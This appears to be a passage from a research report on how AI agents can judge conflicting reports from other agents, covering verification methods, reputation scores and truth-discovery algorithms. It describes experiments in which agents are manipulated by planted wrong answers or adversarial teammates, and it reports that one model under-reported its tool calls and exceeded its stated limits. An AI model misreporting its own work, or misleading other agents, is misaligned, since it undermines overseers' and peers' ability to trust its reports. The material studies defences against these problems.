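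The results reflect this lopsided design. Zhang and colleagues took 33,686 posts from X on which volunteer fact-checkers had written opposing notes, and used the volunteers' ratings to decide which posts counted as supported or refuted. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, CoVer classified 86.0% of the posts correctly, compared with 82.8% for Confact, a rival system that gives more weight to each source's background. But about 81% of the posts were in the refuted group, so a program that labelled every post refuted would score about 81%. CoVer was correct on 97.6% of the refuted posts but only 31.4% of the supported ones. Confact was correct on 86.5% and 65.7%, so its average over the two groups was higher. The difference in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant, and it shrank to half a percentage point when Confact was allowed as many model calls as CoVer.

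CoVer did much better at deciding which of the competing notes deserved priority. It chose correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the best of four rival methods using the same number of calls. Its scoring therefore seems useful for ranking evidence, but its final verdict leans heavily towards rejection. That may suit a receiver about to delete records, because wrongly rejecting a claim only delays the deletion. For an agent that has to pass on a genuine safety warning, leaning towards acceptance would be better.

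CoVer's mistakes often came from sound evidence about something slightly different from the claim. Some documents were correct when written, but the story had since changed. In other cases, the model treated proof that an event happened as proof of the cause the post gave for it. Carefully isolating the claim at the start would prevent some of these errors.

### What a planted wrong answer does

Liu tested how an agent responds to another agent's answer when it has more or less ability to check that answer. Liu gave Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, 53 factual questions, each with one correct answer. In most conditions, the prompt also contained an answer attributed to another agent. The wrong answers were near misses, such as the date something was published instead of the date it happened.

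With full tools, the model could search the web, open pages and run code, and its instructions allowed eight tool calls. In the search-only conditions, it could see search results but not open the pages, and its limit was three calls. The model answered each question four times in each of nine conditions, with no memory of earlier trials. Of the 1,908 trials, 1,902 gave usable results.

| What the model received | Tools | Correct | Gave the planted wrong answer | Mean confidence (0–100) |
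|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer from another agent | Full | 97.6% | 0% | 91.3 |
| Wrong answer first | Full | 95.3% | 4.2% | 90.9 |
| Wrong answer first, with a provenance label | Full | 98.6% | 1.4% | 92.1 |
| Wrong answer after a sealed answer | Full | 98.1% | 1.4% | 95.1 |
| No answer from another agent | Search only | 32.5% | 0% | 45.5 |
| Wrong answer first | Search only | 34.0% | 54.2% | 69.2 |
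| Wrong answer first, with a provenance label | Search only | 33.5% | 49.5% | 63.6 |
| Wrong answer after a sealed answer | Search only | 37.8% | 31.6% | 63.4 |
| Correct answer first | Search only | 99.5% | – | 77.2 |

Tool access made the largest difference. A model that could open pages and run code adopted the planted answer in 4.2% of trials, compared with 54.2% for a model that could only search.

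The *provenance label* made much less difference. It described the answer as an unverified claim from an outside agent with a different owner, sent without evidence, and instructed the model to treat it as a hypothesis to test. Adoption fell by 4.7 points in the search-only condition, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 14.1 points to a rise of 4.8. A question-by-question comparison does show an effect, but it loses statistical significance when Liu leaves out the hardest questions. A likely reason for the weak result is that the model had no means to test the answer.

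Sealing helped more, though mainly in trials where the model already had the right answer. With search only, the model sealed a correct answer in 68 of 209 trials and kept it in 65 of them. It sealed a wrong answer in the other 141 and switched to the planted one in 64 of those. Sealing seems to protect a sound conclusion much better than it protects a guess.

With search only, the planted wrong answer didn't lower accuracy (32.5% without it and 34.0% with it). Most of the answers it replaced were wrong anyway. But it raised the model's confidence from 45.5 to 69.2 and made its mistakes less varied. More than half of all trials ended on the planted answer, which the model had never given without the planting. An agent comparing several such receivers would mistake their growing agreement for confirmation.

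With search only, a model that saw the sender's answer first repeated it 99.5% of the time when that answer was right and 54.2% of the time when it was wrong, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8. Sealed answers were much more informative. They matched the correct answer in 68 trials and the planted one in none, which gives a ratio of 69 after adding one imaginary match to each count, as with the agents' records. However, a sealed answer that differs from the sender's is weak evidence against the sender, because the model on its own was wrong two times in three.

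That ratio of 69 overstates the benefit of sealing, because Liu kept only questions for which the model never produced the planted value when answering from memory. In practice, a sender will often make mistakes that the receiver would also make.

Ignoring senders also means losing the benefit of their correct answers. When the other agent's answer was correct, accuracy in the search-only condition rose from 32.5% to 99.5%. A receiver that kept to its own view to avoid manipulation would have missed this 67-point gain. The most important gap for anyone thinking of adopting the procedure is that the experiment has no condition in which a correct answer arrives after a sealed one, so its results can't establish how much of this gain sealing would preserve.

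All of these figures are exploratory by Liu's own rules. Before collecting any data, Liu publicly registered checks that the experiment had to pass. One required that fewer than 5% of trials in every condition exceed the limit on tool calls. The limits were only instructions to the model, and the transcripts show that it broke them in 15.5% of trials overall and in at least 5% of trials in eight of the nine conditions. Under the registered plan, such a failure ruled out hypothesis tests. Liu published the tests anyway, labelled as exploratory, and plans a repeat in which software enforces the limits.

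The overruns probably didn't cause the main result, because they were equally common, at 18.9%, in the two conditions that produced the 4.2% and the 54.2%. No search-only trial used any tool except search, so the conditions did differ in what the model could do. The comparison between early and late answers is less certain because the prompts for the sealed condition were longer, with extra instructions and a copy of the model's own sealed answer. That difference may account for part of the drop from 54.2% to 31.6%.

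The percentages also don't measure how often agents mislead each other in ordinary work, because Liu selected questions that the model couldn't answer from memory and whose answers didn't appear on the first page of search results. The model never found the answer to 27 of the 53 questions with search alone. Excluding those 27 from the search-only conditions reduces the gap between search only and full tools from 50 points to 23, and the effect of sealing from 23 points to 12, though both effects keep the same direction. The experiment also covers only one model, with prompts in one language.

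### Checks that only look independent

A receiver can follow every step, avoid the sender's sources and tools, and still repeat the sender's mistake. When the two are copies of the same model, they tend to misread things in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found 917 points on which all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed, and the shared answer was wrong on 34% of them. Ten agents of even modest ability would almost never be unanimously wrong that often if their errors were independent. The researchers also cite earlier work that found a model's errors correlate with those of a judge from the same family.

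A check by the same model can still work if the evidence comes from outside the model. A corrupt backup, for example, fails to open whichever model runs the command. The checker also has a narrower job than the original agent and can see a competing answer that the original agent never considered. Zhang and colleagues give these as reasons why VeriHarness improves results without a stronger model. The benefit is smallest when the check is mostly interpretation, such as deciding what a contract clause means, because the same model is then reading the same words twice.

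The researchers found that in about 70% of the cases where the challenger upheld a shared mistake, it had checked a correct intermediate step, but the error came later. It tended to stop where the original attempts had stopped. When the researchers let the model write new checking instructions based on its past failures, it arrived at the same rule in two separate runs: a recalculation that matches the other attempts does not confirm the answer.

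Using different models is one remedy. Rakshit and Flanigan (2025), in *Multi-LLM Verification for Question Answering under Conflicting Contexts*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 on questions whose retrieved documents disagreed. Choosing the best answer from different models' outputs improved the results, but making the models explain their choice didn't always help. A second model can catch mistakes peculiar to the first, but probably not an error in a page that both rely on.

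The receiver should also look at what a sender did to check its claim instead of relying on the sender's description. In 30% of trials in Liu's experiment, the model reported fewer tool calls than the transcript showed, though it had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. The receiver should be just as cautious about a claim labeled "verified" unless the log comes with it.

### What checking costs

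CoVer is cheap because it works on documents it already has. Zhang and colleagues report an average of about five model calls, six seconds and 0.6 cents per claim. Investigating a workspace full of files costs far more. Zhang and colleagues put VeriHarness at $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8 when it only chooses among attempts, and correcting the chosen attempt costs about three times as much. These figures exclude the cost of generating the ten attempts, which is about $4 each, since the researchers spent over $100,000 on roughly 26,000 of them. A receiver with two conflicting reports avoids the expense of generating attempts because the other agents have already done that work.

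Whether a check is worth its price depends on what the receiver would do with the result. After hearing from A and B, the receiver puts the odds that the backup is sound at 8:1, which leaves one chance in nine that it is corrupt. A $4 check that would almost certainly reveal the corruption is worth buying if losing the records would cost more than about $36. But if the customer has already refused consent, the company can't delete the records whatever the restore shows, so even a free check would be pointless. Expected information gain doesn't capture this difference because it measures how much the receiver would learn, regardless of whether the decision could change.

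Sealing also adds work, because the receiver has to investigate before it knows whether it disagrees with anyone. So Liu reserves it for judgments that change what one side owes the other. Routine notices, such as a new software version number, go through with a receipt, and either side can dispute them later.

A hostile sender can exploit the fact that a false claim takes one message to make but may take an hour of work and a person's attention to disprove. Liu calls this response-cost asymmetry and notes that, unlike a flood of network traffic, a lie has no signature for a filter to recognise. Possible defences include making senders put up a deposit, which could be part of their reputation, and auditing a sample of claims. Liu leaves the design of both open. With random audits, the receiver can leave most claims unchecked, because a sender can't tell in advance which of its claims will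 be checked.

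## Building a reputation from a record of checked claims

The receiver can also add the result of each audit to the sender's record, which helps it judge later claims that it can't check. Random audits suit this purpose well, because a receiver that investigates only the claims that look suspicious will record the sender's worst work and underrate the sender.

### Counting right and wrong claims

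Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail's beta reputation system (2002) needs only two counts. If r of a sender's checked claims were right and s were wrong, its score is

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from the imaginary success and failure in the backup example. The formula follows from treating the sender's true rate of being right, p, as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible before the first check. After r right and s wrong claims, the plausibility of each value is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution, and the score is its mean.

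| Record | Score | Range that contains the true rate with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| No checked claims | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 1 right, 0 wrong | 67% | 16% to 99% |
| Agent B: 3 right, 1 wrong | 67% | 28% to 95% |
| Agent A: 95 right, 5 wrong | 94% | 89% to 98% |

An agent with a single right claim gets the same score as B. The score is the probability that the sender's next claim will be right, given its record, so it already accounts for the record's length. A receiver that discounted B's report further because B's record is short would count the shortness twice. The width of the range matters when the receiver decides whose claims to check. One more right claim would raise the score of the agent with a single success from 67% to 75%, but would hardly change A's score.

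With a short record, the score depends heavily on the starting assumption. If the receiver knows that agents of this kind are usually right nine times in ten, it can start from nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. B's score then rises to 86%, so its report is worth 6:1 instead of 2:1. A's score stays between 94% and 95%. The new starting assumption alone lowers the odds that the backup is sound, given both reports, from 8:1 to about 3:1.

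If a sender errs more in one direction, the receiver can keep separate counts for claims that turned out true and claims that turned out false. It can then use the same formula to estimate the sender's true positive and false positive rates.

### Pooling ratings across a network

An agent that is new to the receiver may have a long record with other agents. EigenTrust, which Sep Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed in 2003, pools such records. They built it for file-sharing networks, where an anonymous computer could offer a corrupt or malicious file under an innocent name. Each member i of the network takes its satisfactory downloads from member j, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, and converts the result into a share of its trust:

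sᵢⱼ = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j)

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

Each member's shares add up to 1, so a dishonest member can't boost its friends by giving them enormous ratings.

Suppose the receiver has never dealt with a third agent, D. It gives 0.8 of its trust to A and 0.2 to B. A gives D 0.3 of its own trust, and B gives D 0.6. The receiver's second-hand trust in D is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. EigenTrust repeats this step for the whole network, asking friends of friends and then their friends. If C is the table of all the shares and t is the list of trust values, each round computes

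t ← Cᵀt

until the values stop changing. If the ratings link every member to every other, directly or through others, and don't trap the calculation in a repeating cycle, the final list is the same wherever the calculation starts. A clique whose members rate only each other would soak up trust that never flows out again, so the designers return a fixed fraction of it in every round to a few members chosen in advance.

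The result is a ranking, which limits its use in a dispute. The values across the network add up to 1, so 1,000 equally good agents would each get 0.001, however reliable they were. The receiver therefore can't put D's 0.36 into r/(1 − r) and treat the answer as odds. The subtraction also loses information, since 100 good downloads and 90 bad ones count the same as 10 good and no bad. Setting negative values to zero gives a known cheat the same score as a stranger.

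EigenTrust also assumes that a member who supplies good files is a good judge of other members. An agent that is usually right about backups might rate other agents carelessly. If A and B both rate D based on the same incident, pooling their ratings counts that incident twice.

### Sharing out credit for a joint answer

Both methods need someone to mark each sender's claims separately. When a team of agents discusses a question, often only the final answer gets a mark. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) divides that mark among the agents according to how much each contributed.

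Every agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5. After each question, a judge gives the team's answer a reward from −1 to 1 and each agent a contribution. The update is

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

where η sets how fast scores change. On the next question, a coordinating model sees each agent's answer together with its score and writes the final answer.

If the agents answer without talking to each other, each agent's contribution can be measured by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average change in the reward when the agent's answer is added to those of a group of other agents, taken over all possible groups. If the agents do talk, Shapley values would require a separate conversation for each possible group, so the researchers instead have a language model estimate the contributions from the transcript.

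The paper's worked examples don't follow its printed formula. In one, the team fails and gets a reward of −1, which should lower the score of every agent that contributed. But the score of an agent with a contribution of 0.15 rises from 0.4593 to 0.4617, and the scores of agents with 0.20 don't change. The numbers fit if η is 0.1 and the formula uses each agent's contribution minus 0.20, an equal share among five agents. In that version, a score measures an agent against its teammates, so it isn't a probability of being right either.

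The same example shows how scoring can penalize the wrong agent. The correct answer is D, and two agents end the discussion on D. One of them is the only agent whose score falls, apparently because it had answered C several times earlier. The score of the agent that insisted on C throughout does not fall, even though C became the team's wrong answer.

In the main experiments, each team had five copies of one small model (Llama 3.2, Mistral or Qwen2.5). Two copies tried to answer correctly, and the researchers instructed the other three to slip in subtle errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini acted as judge. Compared with a coordinator without credibility scores, using the scores changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 51, according to the results table. Most changes were gains of 5 to 20 points, which is a useful improvement, but the table doesn't support Ebrahimi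 and colleagues' claim that accuracy rose by 6 to 30 points on all four benchmarks and for every model. The 51-point gain took Llama to 52% on open-ended research questions, so the coordinator without scores must have reached only about 1%, which suggests a fault in the comparison.

The scores did help keep results steady. On multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were adversarial, while the coordinator without scores never exceeded 24%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, simple majority voting did better than the scores, even though three of the five agents were trying to mislead. The adversarial agents sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, which weakened their majority.

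Keeping agents from talking to each other sometimes improved accuracy more than adding credibility scores did. On GSM8K, Llama agents that didn't talk got 54% of questions right when weighted equally and 57.6% with credibility scores. Agents that had scores but also talked got only 47.5%. On a harder mathematics benchmark, talking helped instead, and agents with scores got 40% when they talked and 32.75% when they didn't.

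All of this depends on the judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with the small Llama model as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that a judge strong enough to fix this might be better used to answer the questions directly.

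### Judging the speaker when the content is too hard

A receiver that can't follow a problem may prefer a long, confident and wrong explanation to a short correct answer, so Zhou and colleagues want it to consider who is speaking. In their method, Epistemic Context Learning, a language model reads each sender's answers to earlier questions before it sees the current dispute.

The researchers first tested whether small models use a record they are given. Each model saw a question, the answers of two peers, and five earlier rounds in which one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained the models by rewarding correct final answers. For the test, they swapped the peers so that the one with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right. A model that relied on the record should have failed badly. But the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, which could see both peers'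 reasoning, fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on a set of mathematics problems. It had learned to compare the two current answers and made little use of the record.

In another test, both peers were wrong. The model saw their answers without any reasoning and got 5.4% of the problems right, compared with 64.9% for the same model trained to answer alone. Its training had taught it to pick one of its peers' answers, even when it could have done better by itself.

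Epistemic Context Learning therefore splits the work into two stages:

1. The model reads only the record and writes a profile of each peer. It can't see the current question or anyone's answer to it.
2. The model gets the profile in place of the record, along with the current question and the peers' answers, and gives its own answer.

In one version the model writes the profile freely. In the other it must end by naming the most trustworthy peer, and training rewards it for naming the right one. That reward works only with the separation. When Zhou and colleagues added the reward to a model that saw everything at once, accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model used clues in the current answers to guess which peer to name.

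The record contains earlier questions and each peer's answers but no answer key, so the model has to grade the old answers itself. This makes the method a weaker version of a score built on outside checks, and its success depends heavily on the record being easy to interpret. In the main experiments, one of four peers was always or nearly always right. If a model can confidently answer 40% of the old questions, it has a 92% chance of answering at least one of five, and one is enough to identify a peer that is never wrong. Real agents differ less. If A is right 95% of the time and B 75%, five rounds would put A ahead only about two times in three, even with a perfect answer key.

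The models also had more trouble grading old answers when the questions were harder. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, nearly all the models named the reliable peer more than 85% of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the two small trained models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

For the main results, Zhou and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models and used the larger ones without further training. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro for the version that names a peer, when one peer argued for the right answer and three argued for wrong ones. The last column shows cases where the peer with the perfect record was wrong and another peer was right.

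| Model | Alone | Peers, no record | Record, trusted peer right | Record, trusted peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (trained) | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

With the record, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat a version about eight times its size that had no record (81.1%). Gemini 3 Pro reached 100% on GPQA in one configuration. The GPQA test set has only 40 questions and the other has 90, so one GPQA question is worth 2.5 points and small differences mean little. The gains were also smaller when the peers were four ordinary models trying to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash was the strongest of those peers, and the Gemini models gained little from identifying it, probably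 because its knowledge overlapped with theirs.

The last column of the table shows that when the trusted peer erred, both trained models did worse than they would have done alone. Zhou and colleagues correctly take this drop as proof that the models use the record, but it also means that the models follow a good record even when their own judgment would have served them better. GPT-5-mini was the exception and lost only a few points.

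Whether using the record helps depends on how often the trusted peer errs. For Qwen3-4B, using the record gives better results than ignoring it as long as that peer is wrong on fewer than about 45% of questions. An agent with A's record errs far less often than that. The limit is lower when the receiving agent is already accurate on its own. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90% alone. When shown only its peers' answers, it scored 97.5% if the trusted peer was right and 35.0% if that peer was wrong, so using the record helps only if the peer is wrong less than 12% of the time.

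Zhou and colleagues also tested GPQA with all four peers wrong, but only on the larger, untrained models. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 35.0% with the record and 72.5% without it. Giving it an answer it had worked out separately, much like a sealed answer, raised its score with the record to 55.0%. DeepSeek V3.2 did better with a record in one version, scoring 70.0% with a freely written profile and 57.5% with no record.

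### Whether a model acts on a stated score

A score has no effect if the receiving model ignores it. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven small open-weight models a written summary and a series of readings that supported opposite predictions about a future risk. In one set of tests, the two sources covered different periods, and the newer one was right. In a second set, they covered the same period, but one had half its readings missing or carried a note that its data were corrupted, and the undamaged source was right. Most models lost more accuracy in the second set than in the first. They followed the newer source fairly consistently but often failed to discount the damaged one.

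The models also tended to give more weight to whatever came last in the prompt, so a receiver that reads B's report after A's may lean towards B simply because of the order. When a wrong forecast from an outside tool followed the evidence, some of the Qwen3 models and Google's Gemma were almost never right, although they could have got the answer from the evidence alone.

Carletti and colleagues tested damaged data rather than senders' track records, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters. But the pattern is consistent with Liu's finding that a provenance label changed little, and with the small models' failure to use five rounds of history. A designer who wants reputation to count shouldn't rely on a line in the prompt such as "Agent B: 67%". Ordinary code can multiply the likelihood ratios and pass on the resulting odds, which will be the same whatever order the reports arrive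 in.

### What the score doesn't cover

A's 95 right claims out of 100 may combine two very different records. Suppose 90 of the claims concerned storage and all were right, while the other ten concerned customers and five were wrong. A's report is then worth 91:1 on storage, but only 1:1 on whether the customer consented. The overall figure of 94% is too low for storage and too high for customers. Scoring each subject separately solves this, but it splits one long record into several short ones, and a score based on a short record depends more on the starting assumption.

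Records also go out of date. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, notes that a measured score can become stale when someone updates or retrains the model behind an agent. The agent keeps its name and its 95 successes, but a different system is now making the claims. The receiver could restart the record from zero. A gentler option in the beta reputation system is to shrink the old counts slightly with each new result. If each new claim multiplies the earlier counts by 0.95, the record never holds more than the equivalent of 20 claims. A sender with a long perfect record that started getting every claim wrong would fall below 50% after 14 claims. Without the shrinking, a sender with 100 successes would need more than 100 failures. The drawback is that even a sender that is never wrong can't score above about 95%.

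An agent's report of its own quality is a poor substitute for a record. Prakash simulated a program that assigns tasks to whichever of ten agents reports the highest quality. True quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95, and three agents overstated theirs by enough to top the list. The program always chose one of those three, and the work had an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing agents at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality. Prakash calls this the provenance paradox because information meant to improve the choice made it worse.

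The result follows almost directly from the set-up, in which the exaggerators were poor agents with the highest claims. Across 36 variations, relying on self-reports was worse than choosing at random in only ten, mostly where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated and did so heavily. The abstract's claim that the paradox "emerges reliably" when dishonest agents are present is therefore too strong. The check with real models is also weak evidence, since it used ten tasks and three versions of Claude, one of which was also the judge. Choosing by self-report scored 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random and choosing by verified quality both scored 9.30, so verification showed no advantage over chance.

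The advice to record where each score came from holds up. Prakash separates scores that an agent gives itself, scores from observed performance, scores that a trusted third party vouches for, and results from an outside benchmark. In *LDP* (2026), an earlier paper on the same protocol for delegating work, final answers did not improve significantly when agents received accurate notes on the source of results and the sender's confidence, and they got worse when the notes were inaccurate. An agent that can't tell whether a 95% score was measured or merely claimed may therefore do better without the score.

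### Starting again under a new name

A bad record deters an agent only if the agent has to keep it. An agent that was right on two of ten claims has a beta score of 25%, so a yes from it counts against a claim. If its owner can register it again under a new name, its score returns to 50% and its yes no longer counts against the claim. A receiver that assumes new agents are right nine times in ten would treat the same yes as 9:1 evidence for the claim. Trusting new agents this much helps honest newcomers, but it also gives agents with bad records more reason to change their names.

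Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Where anyone can easily take a new identity, a community can't safely treat strangers much better than members with bad records, because many of the strangers may be those members under new names. Honest newcomers then have to start with low standing and earn trust, which is the social cost in the title. EigenTrust comes close to this policy, since an agent that nobody has rated gets no trust unless the designers chose in advance to trust it.

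Friedman and Resnick consider charging an entry fee, which makes each fresh start expensive but also keeps out honest agents that can't pay. They also consider identities that can be anonymous but that each participant can obtain only once. For software agents, the nearest equivalent may be to attach the record to the company or person that runs the agent, since a new agent takes seconds to create and a new company usually takes longer. The receiver can also check a newcomer's claims more often at first, so that an honest agent doesn't have a low reputation for long.

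## Estimating reliability when no answer is known

Sometimes the receiver can't check any claims, so it has no record on which to base the agents' reputations. It may hold hundreds of reports from dozens of agents about files or events it can't access. *Truth discovery* algorithms simultaneously estimate which sources are reliable and which claims are true, using only the pattern of agreement among the reports.

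Truth discovery algorithms rely on the circular principle that sources are reliable if their claims are true, and claims are probably true if reliable sources make them (Li, Gao and colleagues, *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, 2015). An algorithm typically starts by trusting every source equally. It uses that trust to judge the claims, uses those judgments to revise its trust in each source, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

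This can't settle a dispute when only A and B have answered. If they contradict each other on every question, both have the same support.

The pattern of agreement among three sources may contain less information than it seems to. Li, Gao and colleagues' survey gives an example in which three sources state the birthplaces of six politicians. A majority vote puts Barack Obama's birth in Kenya, because Sources 1 and 3 say so. In the survey's table, truth discovery returns Hawaii, which only Source 2 gives, but the pattern of agreement can't produce that result. Sources 2 and 3 agree about Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, and all three sources differ about Gandhi. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 on Washington and with Source 3 on Obama. Sources 2 and 3 are therefore in the same position, and an algorithm that starts by treating them alike has no basis for ranking Source 2 higher. Readers prefer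 Source 2 because they already know where Obama was born. With more questions, an algorithm can favor a lone source's answer if other sources support most of its remaining answers and rarely support those of the sources that contradict it.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic statistical version in 1979. They wanted to estimate the error rates of clinicians who had assessed the same patients, whose true condition was unknown. For yes-or-no claims, their model gives each source s a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and assumes that sources err independently. Let q be the current probability that a claim is true, which commonly starts as the share of sources that say yes. The algorithm alternates between two steps.

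1. It estimates the sources from the claims:

tprₛ = (sum of q over the claims s calls true) / (sum of q over all the claims s judges)

fprₛ = (sum of 1 − q over the claims s calls true) / (sum of 1 − q over all the claims s judges)

2. It estimates the claims from the sources, taking the starting odds from the average q:

odds that the claim is true = starting odds × Π tprₛ/fprₛ (sources saying yes) × Π (1 − tprₛ)/(1 − fprₛ) (sources saying no)

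Suppose an agent says yes to three claims whose current probabilities of being true are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and no to a fourth with a probability of 0.5. Its estimated true positive rate is 2.0/2.5, or 80%, and its estimated false positive rate is 1.0/1.5, or 67%. In the next step, a yes from this agent multiplies the odds of a claim by only 1.2.

The second step multiplies likelihood ratios as the receiver did for the backup, but the error rates are now estimates that depend on the answers. For questions with more than two possible answers, each source gets a table showing how often it gives each answer for each possible correct answer.

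Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation. Each round makes the observed reports at least as probable under the model as before, but the process can still settle on a poor solution. The model would fit the reports exactly as well if every estimated answer were reversed and each source's two rates were swapped, so the reports alone can't show whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong. Starting from the share of yes votes resolves this ambiguity in the majority's favour.

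### TruthFinder and Sums

Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu's TruthFinder (2008) uses one trust value per source. Pasternack and Roth (2010), in *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)*, give its basic form, where T(s) is the trust in a source and B(c) the belief in a claim:

T(s) = average of B(c) over the claims s makes

B(c) = 1 − Π (1 − T(s)), over the sources that make claim c

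The second equation treats a claim as false only if every source behind it is wrong. Two sources with a trust of 0.8 give a claim a belief of 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, and three such sources give a contradictory claim 0.992. Contradictory claims can't both be that probable, but the formula gives these values because it ignores sources that disagree. Pasternack and Roth call the method "pseudoprobabilistic" for this reason.

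Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, set out the full version, which computes belief in three stages:

σ(c) = −Σ ln(1 − T(s)), over the sources that make claim c

σ*(c) = σ(c) + ρ Σ σ(c′) · sim(c, c′), over the other answers c′ to the same question

B(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γσ*(c)))

The middle line lets similar answers support each other, to a degree set by ρ. For example, a bookseller that lists two of a book's three authors lends some support to one that lists all three. The factor γ reduces every score to allow for sources that aren't independent. With γ at 0.1 and no similar answers, the beliefs of 0.96 and 0.992 fall to 0.58 and 0.62. Since γ is the same for every source, it penalises copies and honest reports alike.

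Sums is simpler. Pasternack and Roth adapted it from Jon Kleinberg's 1999 method for ranking web pages:

T(s) = Σ B(c), over the claims s makes

B(c) = Σ T(s), over the sources that make claim c

Every belief starts at 0.5. After each step, the algorithm divides all the trust values by the largest trust value, and all the beliefs by the largest belief, so the numbers don't grow without limit. Because trust is a sum, a source can gain it by making many claims, even if few of them are right. Pasternack and Roth's alternative, Average·Log, multiplies a source's average belief by the logarithm of its number of claims, so a long record still raises trust, but much less.

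### Three copies against two right sources

Suppose five agents answer three questions. Two work independently and get every answer right. The other three are copies of one source, and they give the same wrong answer to each question. Sums produces these values:

| Round | Trust in each right source | Trust in each copy | Belief in the right answers | Belief in the copied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
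| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |

In the first round, each right answer gets two units of support and each wrong one gets three. That lowers trust in the right sources to two thirds, which weakens their answers further. Each later round multiplies their trust by two thirds again, so it tends to zero. A simple vote would also have chosen the wrong answers, but only by three to two, whereas Sums makes them look nearly certain.

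The reports would look the same if the three agreeing agents had worked independently and been right, and the other two had been wrong, so a system cannot distinguish reliability from copying by agreement alone.

Outside checks can break this circularity. Suppose the receiver checks one question after Sums has settled on the copies' answers. It fixes belief in the right answer at 1 and in the wrong one at 0, then keeps running the algorithm, rescaling beliefs on the two unchecked questions each round so that the larger is 1. On those questions, belief in the copied answers stays at 1, while belief in the right answers rises from almost nothing to about 0.33, 0.56 and 0.70 over three rounds, and approaches 1. The two sides converge to a tie because each right source ends up with 1.5 times the trust of each copy, but there are three copies and only two right sources.

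If the receiver checks two questions, the right sources win. Their answer to the remaining question leads by four to three in the first round, and belief in the copied answer then halves every round. But a fourth copy would have turned the earlier tie into a win for the wrong answers, and seven copies would outvote the right sources even after two checks. Copying an agent can take far fewer resources than checking a claim, so a dishonest owner could add copies faster than the receiver can check claims.

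The checks have so little effect because Sums still raises the copies' scores when they agree on unchecked questions. Scoring sources only on checked claims would put the right sources at 67% and the copies at 33% after a single check, however many copies there were. On yes-or-no questions, the copies' support would then count against a claim.

Pasternack and Roth developed a more general way to add outside knowledge. After each round, their method adjusts the beliefs as little as possible to satisfy rules such as "Los Angeles is more populous than Wichita". When the knowledge was vital, correcting every round worked better than correcting once at the end, because the algorithm could learn from the corrections which sources to trust. A single correction at the end worked better when a rule wasn't always true, such as the rule that cities grow.

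### Which algorithms win

Waguih and Berti-Équille compared 12 algorithms, including TruthFinder, on five real datasets. The table gives each algorithm's precision, the share of its accepted answers that were correct.

| Data | Majority vote | Best algorithm | Precision of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of books, from booksellers | 98.0% | 3-Estimates, which also estimates how hard each question is | 99.4% |
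| Flight times and gates | 82.1% | Accu, which discounts suspected copies | 91.1% |
| Weather | 63.1% | TruthFinder | 64.4% |
| City populations, from Wikipedia edits | 82.1% | AccuNoDep, which assumes that sources are independent | 85.4% |
| Biographical facts, from Wikipedia | 70.7% | 2-Estimates, which counts disagreement against a claim | 70.9% |

A different algorithm does best on each dataset, and the gain over voting is small except on the flights. Waguih and Berti-Équille conclude that none has a clear advantage over voting once running time is considered. The table omits a method with the same two alternating steps as Dawid–Skene, which scored 100% on the books. That score means little, because the method's other scores imply that its test set contained no false claims.

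Tests on artificial data varied how reliable the sources were. When most sources were usually right, nearly every algorithm came close to 100% accuracy. When 80% of the sources were always wrong and each question had only a few possible answers, most algorithms did worse than random guessing. Accuracy improved as the number of possible answers grew, because the wrong sources then scattered their votes. Yes-or-no disputes like the one about the backup don't get this benefit, because there is only one wrong answer and agents that are wrong always agree on it.

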